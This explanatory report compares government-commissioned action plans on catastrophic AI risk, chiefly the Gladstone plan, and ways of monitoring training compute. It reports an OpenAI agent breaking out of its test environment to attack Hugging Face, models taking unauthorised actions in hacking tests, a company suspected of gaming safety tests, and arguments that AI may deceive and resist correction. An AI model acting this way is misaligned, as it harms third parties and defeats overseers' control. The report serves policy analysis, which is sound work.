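# Government-commissioned action plans for catastrophic AI risk: what they propose and how they compare

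## What a commissioned action plan is, and which documents are compared

A commissioned action plan for AI risk is a set of recommendations that a government requests from people outside it and is free to ignore. An early example from the United States predates the current generation of AI systems. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a fifteen-member body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to recommend what the country should do about AI to protect its security. The commission's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, focused mainly on competition with China and on attacks that AI would make easier, and gave little space to the possibility that AI systems might escape human control.

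Later plans give that possibility much more weight. The fullest is *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), referred to here as the Gladstone plan. The US State Department paid for it, and Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs US officials on AI, produced it. The plan proposes a programme that begins with interim safeguards inside the United States and ends with international law. Official American and Chinese plans, international scientific assessments, a British parliamentary report and think-tank proposals have since followed. These documents differ in who requested them and what force they have, and a reader who mistakes one kind for another will misjudge how strongly a government supports a recommendation.

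### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or of comparably severe and lasting harm, up to human extinction. Harris and colleagues defined catastrophic events as reaching up to extinction but gave no minimum. The minimum matters in practice because a cyberattack that ruins one company falls below it, while one that cuts off a region's power and water for weeks could well fall above it.

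Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. OpenAI's GPT-4, which the Gladstone plan used as a yardstick in February 2024, has long since stopped being one of them. The term also excludes specialised models, such as one that designs proteins, even if such a model would be more useful than a chatbot to someone making biological weapons.

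Most of the plans deal with two routes to catastrophe, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot stop it. If thieves steal a model and use it to attack a bank, that is weaponization, because the model does what its new operators want. If their attack program then spreads to targets they never chose and keeps running despite their attempts to halt it, the attack has become a loss of control.

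Harris and colleagues used "loss of control" more narrowly, for a future system so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain it. In the summer of 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised the attack, but the company could still shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. The incident is therefore better described as a failure of containment, and a warning, than as a loss of control under even the broader definition.

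An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and modify it. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total number of operations in training measures how much computation a developer used to train a model. If 10,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers advertise speed in operations per second, often abbreviated FLOPS. A legal threshold in FLOP applies to the total, which a developer can reach with fewer chips by running them longer.

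### What makes a plan "commissioned"

A commissioned plan is one that a government orders and other people write, and it binds nobody. The Gladstone plan is an example. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report on AI in October 2022. The bureau deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, a four-person company, won the $250,000 federal contract and delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024.

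Harris and colleagues worked on the plan for thirteen months and spoke with more than two hundred people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI developers. According to a notice on the first page, the authors alone are responsible for the contents, and their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. They also warned that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed vetting by specialists. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions, so what the bureau decided about AI is unknown.

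Gladstone helped create the demand for the plan it was commissioned to write. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who run the company, had been briefing officials on AI risk since 2021, and the bureau invited bids only after a briefing from Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive. Gladstone also had a stake in part of its advice, because the plan calls for heavy spending on teaching officials about AI, which, as TIME noted, is Gladstone's business. That stake is a reason to judge the recommendation on its merits, but it does not show that the recommendation is wrong.

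Officials who write about AI risk also face pressures. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) covers the small Commerce Department unit that assesses new AI models, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the President could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The unit has also stopped publishing its research. An outside author under contract is not in this chain of command, but may hope for another contract.

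### Four kinds of document that resemble it

Officials who write a government's own plan are also in a position to carry it out. President Trump ordered *America's AI Action Plan* by executive order in January 2025, and White House officials published it that July. The plan is not a statute, but it states what the administration intends. Federal agencies take instructions from the White House, whereas the Gladstone plan has no comparable authority behind it.

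China's closest counterpart is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025. The national internet emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, led research institutes and companies in drafting it, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework covers both loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is official guidance and isn't legally binding. Because a state body led the drafting, the framework belongs with the 2025 White House plan, even though companies helped draft it.

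A scientific assessment describes the risks and the evidence for them but recommends no policy. One example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It continues a series that governments began after their 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. A second example is the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, dated 1 July 2026. Scientists and experts from all five UN regions prepared it for a meeting of governments in Geneva later that month. The General Assembly had asked the panel for findings that were relevant to policy but did not prescribe it.

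The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes close to offering an action plan. It warned that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards around them, and that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may get it too late to use it. The warning implies that governments should act quickly, but the panel's mandate does not let it choose between measures such as a licensing agency, an export control and a treaty. The panel's next annual report is meant to inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

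A parliamentary inquiry also recommends policy, but legislators start it on their own authority. A House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (the UK committee report) on 18 November 2026. By convention, the British government replies to such a report within two months, but it may reject every recommendation. An unsolicited proposal is one that no government ordered and none has to answer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published one in August 2026 (the IFP report), with 23 recommendations on automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems.

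### Two borderline cases

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025 may not be specific enough to count as an action plan, because it sets out principles and declines to endorse any bill. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert help in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The report is not binding, and was written by an outside working group led by scholars from Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

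The California report still counts as a commissioned plan because the group favoured measures that a legislature can enact or be criticised for not enacting, unlike a finding about what AI systems can do. These measures include more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report leaves the drafting to others, whereas Harris and colleagues named the agencies they wanted and specified what each should do.

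The Super Intelligence Force is harder to classify, because it is an official body that will write one report and has ordered another. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, five days after an executive order that made "super intelligence" the US government's term for AI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, its task is to coordinate federal policy to keep the country's lead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and it answers to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

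Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employment policy.

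Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The reported charter also lists two outside participants, former White House AI "czar" David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

The task force has 120 days to report to the President. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* gives the subject as the risks of AI and what responsibility the federal government should have for it. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the possible effects of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches to the government. Some of those who will answer these questions have already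 taken a position. The day before the announcement, Axios published an interview in which Bessent called on the industry to police itself.

The 120-day period began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so it ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts appointed by the President. The Council is to evaluate three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". Weaponization falls mostly under the first two areas and loss of control under the last. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according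 to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The Force's own report will be a government plan, because serving officials lead the work. The Council's report has the three features of a commissioned plan, though the Council is closer to its client than Gladstone was. If the report only evaluates risks and proposes no measures, however, it will be an assessment rather than a commissioned plan.

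The Force's powers in the meantime are unclear. CNA calls it a group of advisers. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained, according to MeriTalk, that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models. The Force's leaders can still use the powers of their own offices, particularly Ferguson's powers over companies, without any grant of authority to the Force.

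Neither the Force nor the Council had published a report by 4 December 2026. The Force met on 12 November to discuss cyberattack reporting. On 3 December it met the six companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord, dated 29 September 2026, is a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, so the first deadline will pass before the Force reports.

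### The documents side by side

| Document | Date | Ordered by | Written by | Legal status | Risks addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, *Final Report* | March 2021 | US Congress | Fifteen commissioners | Advice | Rivalry with China; AI-enabled attacks |
| Gladstone plan | 26 February 2024 | US State Department | Harris and colleagues | Advice, with an official disclaimer | Weaponization; loss of control |
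| California report | June 2025 | Governor of California | Academic working group | Advice, as principles | Misuse; malfunction; wider social harms |
| 2025 White House plan | July 2025 | US President | White House officials | Executive policy, not statute | Loss of the US lead; biological and cyber threats |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* | September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | CNCERT/CC, with institutes and companies | Guidance | Weaponization; loss of control; everyday harms |
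| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Governments, after the Bletchley summit | Over 100 experts | Assessment | Misuse; malfunction, including loss of control; wider social harms |
| UN preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | UN General Assembly | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assessment | Seven domains, including security, the economy and human rights |
| IFP report | August 2026 | Nobody | Institute for Progress | Unsolicited proposal | Risks of automated AI research |
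| The Accord | 29 September 2026 | US administration | Joint commitment with six companies | Voluntary pledge | Models acting outside authorised limits |
| UK committee report | 18 November 2026 | The committee itself | Members of Parliament | Advice; government expected to reply | AI safeguards, alongside economic growth |
| President's Council report | Unpublished; commissioned 15 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Advice | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; model control |
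| Super Intelligence Force report | Due 12 February 2027 | US President | The Force | Advice to the President | AI risks across critical sectors; effects of excessive regulation |

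## The 2024 plan written for the US State Department

The Gladstone plan relies mainly on interviews for evidence, so its weight depends partly on whom its authors interviewed. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that they spoke to more than two hundred people, including executives, policy staff, safety researchers and model builders at the top AI companies, academics in the United States and Britain, AI auditors, civil society groups, and people who doubted that AI posed serious risks. The team also held workshops where US government specialists in weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations.

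The authors knew many of the field's leading figures before the project began. According to TIME, the Harris brothers had run an AI company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator when Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, led it. People can be more candid with someone they know than with a stranger. But the interviewees weren't a random sample, so their answers can't show how common any worry was among the companies' staff.

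The State Department distanced itself from the plan. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that an official confirmed the department had commissioned the plan but repeated the disclaimer on the plan's first page. That June, the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult.

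### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues grouped their recommendations into five "lines of effort". The executive branch would begin by putting interim safeguards in place within one to three years, without waiting for Congress. It would set up an AI Observatory to follow developments in advanced AI, and require developers to meet safety and security rules overseen by a task force drawn from several agencies. It would also control the supply chain for advanced AI, which includes chips, cloud computing and the models themselves.

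The second line of effort is preparedness. Federal agencies would form working groups, train officials, agree on the warning signs of a dangerous incident and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. Under the third, which is technical, the government would fund AI safety research and write and update safety and security standards. Some of the research money would go to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The plan's summary doesn't say how many years preparedness or research would take, but both are meant to build up the government's abilities before permanent law is in place.

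The plan's fourth line of effort is legislation, which Congress would carry out over four years or more. Legislators would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and license developers. They would also settle who is liable for harm and define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.

The last line of effort is international. American diplomats would soon start building agreement on the risks, and would later seek a treaty, an agency to verify compliance, and joint supply-chain controls with allies.

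The authors described the details as "semi-flexible", and existing offices could do some of the work that the plan assigns to new ones. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the team had tried to settle the frameworks but leave some details open until officials knew what state AI was in.

### Why the order matters

Harris and colleagues put the measures that a president could take quickly before the ones that need a statute, because Congress might need years to create a regulator. Without early controls, chips would spread to more countries in those years, and developers might publish models that nobody could recall.

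Preparedness also has to come before licensing, because the regulator would have no principled way to limit training until the contingency planners had said how much warning they needed. The regulator would then restrict training so that the breakout timeline, the time another actor would need to match the best current model from scratch, was at least that long.

The first step may have the weakest legal footing. The full plan lists four existing laws that the executive branch might use to impose safeguards on private companies. One is the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. The plan acknowledges that the four laws might not apply.

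If the government could not compel developers to follow the interim safeguards, the plan proposed asking them to do so voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who published a long review of the plan, expected this to fail. He thought the major developers would not accept a voluntary pause at 10^26 FLOP without much stronger evidence that one was needed, and that cloud companies would not cooperate either.

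Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, according to Fortune (2026), but only after their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking abilities. The companies were responding to particular incidents and set their own terms, whereas the fallback would have had them stop at a set amount of computation, before any incident occurred.

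Early controls would also give Congress only a limited time to act. According to TIME, the authors accepted that better algorithms produce more capable models from less computation, and that limits on computing power might eventually become impractical.

### The case for acting

The argument for this programme has four premises: competition pushes developers to neglect safety, thieves could steal their models, an advanced system could escape control, and ordinary policymaking is too slow. The quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

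#### Competition between developers

Harris and colleagues based their case that developers are racing mainly on incentives. The leading companies have said openly that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Harris and colleagues define as a system that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically important fields. The authors expected the first company to build AGI would take most of the economic rewards. Each company therefore gains by moving fast, while money spent on safety brings no immediate return, although the authors granted that some companies spend it out of genuine concern.

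TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes some of the interviews behind the plan. One employee worried about a lax attitude to safety at a company that did not want to slow down. An expert with direct knowledge of an unnamed company's practices, possibly the same company, believed that it was gaming its safety tests. The plan omits the names of people and companies to protect its sources, so outsiders cannot check these accounts. Mowshowitz objected that a few alarming quotations might come from the most worried handful among two hundred people. He wanted to know what share of those asked thought their company was unprepared.

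Since then, employees have made similar complaints in public. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left, and Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, but a letter from that many employees is far better evidence of widespread concern than a few anonymous remarks. The pauses of 2026 are evidence against these complaints, since they show that a company can stop for a while even when its rivals might not.

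#### Weak security

Many technical staff at the leading companies privately thought their employers' defences could not withstand a sophisticated attacker's sustained attempts at theft. Harris and colleagues concluded that such attempts would probably succeed unless the government helped the companies, if they had not already.

The brothers later gave The Washington Times examples. They said that researchers took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and that a security official at one company saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared in public rankings. That reasoning is poor, since a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

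Independent sources support the general claim. The research organisation RAND studied how to protect model weights, a model's trained parameters, from theft and concluded that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require investment to start immediately. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, explains why companies might still spend too little. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company that is alone in paying for strong security also falls behind its competitors. Nevo adds that the leading companies' public commitments show no current plan to secure their systems robustly.

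The evidence that theft has already happened on a large scale is weaker. Edouard Harris told the newspaper that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no confirmed case of a stolen model. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* mentions that the Justice Department had charged a Chinese national with trying to take other proprietary AI information for two Chinese companies. Mowshowitz found it strange that no stolen model had surfaced, and guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt.

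#### Loss of control

The argument is that people could lose control of an advanced system even if it isn't malicious. A system that competently pursues almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and gains influence over its surroundings, and deceiving people may also help. If its goal differs from what its developers intended, it may resist correction.

According to Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Harris and colleagues wrote that there was no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely. They relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach they said had "significant limitations". Mowshowitz accepted the argument but thought it left out another route to the same outcome. Even if developers solved alignment, people competing with one another might keep handing decisions to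 AI systems, because those who refused would fall behind.

The best-known numbers in the plan come from technical staff at frontier companies, who put the chance of AI causing "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. As Egan noted, the plan describes these estimates as informal and probably biased. After publication, one of the Harris brothers said the team had asked only five to ten people. He called the 20% figure somewhat anomalous, but said that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. The question was also vague, and Mowshowitz pointed out that an election swung by AI might count as such an effect.

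No AI catastrophe of the kind the plan describes occurred in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates. Suppose one person put the risk for the year at 20% and another put it at practically zero. The first person still gave an 80% chance of no catastrophe, so a year without one shifts the odds in the second person's favour by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the first person's estimate were 4%, the factor would be 1/0.96, or about 1.04.

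Other estimates look similar, but they cover AI's future as a whole, so they do not corroborate a 4% to 20% risk in a single year. In a 2022 poll by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question specified loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes researchers who put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher.

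One person interviewed for the plan said their company lacked the containment measures to stop an AGI from escaping. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports that worry about containment, even for a less capable system, but it is not evidence of the greater danger described in the plan, a system that nobody can stop.

#### Slow policymaking

Harris and colleagues argued that AI was advancing so quickly that events could overtake a policy before it took effect. When they published the plan, Congress had not passed an AI law. In September 2026, two and a half years later, the White House was still relying on a voluntary Accord.

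Bipartisan legislation in the summer of 2026, however, raised the possibility of the government intervening to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. OpenAI and Anthropic also published proposals for federal rules within eight days of each other. Anthropic's proposal would set up government testing similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft.

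Those proposals also help to explain the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework described federal preemption, under which national rules would override state laws, in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk or the institutions that would assess models. Officials would have to build most of what the system needed to work. Even if Congress agreed on the aim, the technical work would take years, which supports the plan's order, with interim measures first.

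The plan acknowledges that early regulation could "prove harmful" if AGI arrives more slowly than expected. It cites public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia that AGI could arrive by 2028, but cautions that companies may have reasons to exaggerate what their systems will soon do.

### How critics received it

Mowshowitz agreed with most of the plan's account of the danger and thought the outline of its programme sound. He did not think it would persuade an informed sceptic, because its interviews were anecdotal and its arguments already familiar. He also thought it left out the best objections to regulation: governments often regulate badly, Congress may distort a careful proposal, and large companies may turn the resulting rules to their own advantage.

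Mowshowitz disagreed mainly about how strict the rules should be. He thought the plan's example limits on training were far too low, since the strictest would have covered models already in public use. Gladstone replied that all the numbers illustrated how to calculate consistent limits and were not recommendations. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but still expected people to treat the numbers as proposals.

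David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the plan contained "a lot of hype" but also described real threats. He doubted that AGI was near, but he liked the proposal to secure the supply chain and thought the five lines of effort offered good ways forward. He was pessimistic about any government's ability to control AI through law. He also wanted attention paid to present harms such as biased algorithms and deepfakes. Krietzberg, who had read the whole plan, criticised it for leaving out those harms and for basing its case on a technology that did not exist.

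Supporters valued the plan's urgency more than its evidence. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, called it "extremely important" because it urged the government to act fast.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the United States was extremely unlikely to outlaw training AI above a set amount of computation unless some outside shock changed its approach. He was commenting only on that recommendation, as TIME had summarized it, and not on the whole plan. The attack on Hugging Face might count as such a shock. It brought stronger measures into public debate, but the Accord that followed contains no ban of this kind.

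The Harris brothers expected much of the industry to find their recommendations overzealous. Jeremie Harris argued that a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everybody and deprive the world of the technology's benefits. Mark Beall, the third author, left Gladstone to start a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety. It launched the day the plan came out and aimed to get safety legislation passed by the end of 2024.

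### What the authors proposed next

Gladstone AI followed the plan with a policy guide for Congress. It presented the guide as a continuation of its work for the State Department and called better practices at AI companies an urgent matter of national security.

In April 2025 the brothers published their next large work, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), about a possible national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It covers who should own such a project, how to pay for it and who should be in its chain of command. Like the 2024 plan, it covers export controls and the control of AI systems, but it has much more on spies, staff vetting and the physical protection of data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. The public version has passages blacked out.

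The brothers spent a year on the research and visited a working data centre. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they concluded that relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading AI data centres for months, and that spies could steal models from them. They thought sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably had the same weaknesses. Edouard Harris warned that the country could end up with dozens of sites that nobody could refit to the necessary standard. This extends the 2024 plan's argument about timing from chips and published models to data centres, because security that is feasible at the design stage may be impossible to add later.

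## Monitoring computing power and AI development

A government cannot secure a data centre or regulate a model that it doesn't know about. Monitoring means that the state learns who is training which AI models, where, and with how much computing power, but has no say in whether the training goes ahead. For example, a developer might have to tell an agency in April about a training run planned for June, which becomes licensing if the developer must also wait for the agency's approval. In practice, monitoring can work somewhat like licensing, because an official who hears of a run two months early can call the company and object.

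### Four ways to monitor

The simplest way to monitor AI development is to require developers to report their large training runs. Developers know what they are training, but they may misreport it, and a government can compel only the companies within its jurisdiction.

Cloud providers can also identify their customers, much as banks must. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require companies that supply computing power for AI to do this, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. Frontier training takes so much computation that many developers rent it, so a cloud company may notice a new developer before any regulator does. The provider knows who pays and how many chips they use, but may not know what they are training. A front company can also hide the real customer unless the provider checks who owns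 it.

One way to check a chip's location is to have a server send it a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 200 km away. A chip smuggled to another continent could not reply in time. The IFP report urged Congress in August 2026 to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks mandatory.

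A location check does not show who is using a chip. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. If the chips were in Thailand lawfully, they would have passed a location check. Devices that record how chips are working might have revealed more. For example, a meter on a data centre's power supply could help show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, without exposing anyone's data. None of this technology is mature yet.

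Intelligence agencies would have to cover whatever foreign companies and governments don't disclose. IFP wants them to find out where competitors hold large amounts of computing power and how they use it, drawing on satellite and infrared images, informants, intercepted communications and records of the chip trade. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, and infrared images may suggest how heavily it is being used, but neither shows what model is being trained there. IFP therefore also wants the agencies to collect information from Chinese AI companies, their suppliers and their regulators.

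### How to calculate training compute

The total FLOP for a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Utilisation, the share of their peak speed that chips achieve, is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, so the total computation is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

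An outsider who can count the chips but has to guess their utilisation can only estimate a range. The same run comes to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. Many chips also perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two developers can do similar work and report different totals.

### The American reporting rule

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful general-purpose models and large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent known developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September, it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made reporting routine.

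The draft applied to American companies and individuals, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The notices would have had to include plans for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS about the training, the security around it, who held the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

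The example run above uses three times the 10^26 threshold. A developer using the same type of chip, at the same utilisation and for the same duration, would cross the threshold with about 32,000 chips. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the lowest threshold. The rule would therefore not have affected universities and small companies unless they had computing power on the scale of the largest developers.

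The cluster threshold covers different cases from the threshold for training runs. The 100,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of exactly 10^20 operations per second, so one more chip would make the cluster reportable. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster half as large would stay below the hardware threshold but could still complete a reportable run in 58 days.

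Under quarterly reporting, a run that short could have ended before BIS learned of it. A company that filed its notice on 15 April and decided a week later to start a 29-day run could have finished in May. Its next notice would not have been due until 15 July, and BIS would have sent its questions only after that.

Specialised models were another difficulty. The executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold, and BIS planned a separate survey for them. The example cluster would pass the lower threshold in about 42 minutes. A low threshold makes sense where a small model might be dangerous, but it also applies to far more developers.

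The draft counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training, as training. It did not make clear whether to add up the operations from each stage. If a developer spent 7 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would exceed it alone.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the government demand information from companies. It reasoned that military suppliers would need advanced models, so officials had to know which companies were building them and whether the models were safe and secure. The policy analyst Daniel Castro told TechTarget that the rule was less well justified where it addressed foreign adversaries exploiting American models. TechTarget reported that he thought officials would do better to assess what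 access bad actors had to all AI models, including those from other countries. He was right that a reporting requirement does not keep a model from anyone, but officials could have used the reports to identify which models were worth protecting.

BIS had not finalized the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. The power to demand information came from the Act, so a later president could order similar reports without new legislation, provided Congress keeps the Act in force.

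### What the plans propose

The Gladstone plan would have assigned monitoring to an AI Observatory, which VentureBeat describes as a government centre for evaluating and analysing AI threats and sharing information. Harris and colleagues wanted it to keep the government's knowledge of the field current and reliable. The rest of their plan depends on that knowledge, because officials cannot work out a breakout timeline without knowing who has how many chips.

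The example rules aimed for a breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4. Outside researchers have estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An actor with 1,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example would need 2 × 10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds, or about 19 months. To enforce even this target, the Observatory would have had to track everyone with more than roughly 1,000 such chips, at home and abroad. Better algorithms would lower that number of chips each year.

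The 2025 White House plan concentrates on monitoring other countries. It recommends that agencies follow foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security, a proposal that the think tank IAPS singled out. It also suggests exploring location checks on advanced chips. The law firm Davis Polk warned that the plan's security concerns could create problems with customer monitoring for companies that sell computing power remotely. The plan does not propose requiring American developers to report training runs. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, describes AI as too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

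IFP recommends that American companies voluntarily publish more information about their AI development. This would include how each company divides its computing power between initial training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers, and the gap in ability between the models it has released and those it uses internally. IFP opposes a legal mandate to publish this information. Under its plan, Congress would require companies to disclose only how they manage risk and how they intend their models to behave.

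AI companies have voluntarily disclosed technical information before. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published findings in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. IFP argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general technical facts already, so publishing them would not help a rival much. But competition has grown since those disclosures, and IFP acknowledges that companies now keep much of the crucial information to themselves. IFP's proposal would let companies stay silent, and those whose progress would alarm regulators have the most reason to do so.

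Other proposals in the IFP report would reduce that problem. The Commerce Department unit that assesses new models would place staff inside frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects and internal use of models. BIS would also build a registry of advanced chips from their makers' sales records. Officials could use it to see who had bought the hardware for a large run, even if no developer had announced one.

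### What the law requires now

US federal law does not generally require developers to report large training runs. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but they do not have to announce a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks. Both laws cover models that companies use only internally, according to IFP, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated AI research.

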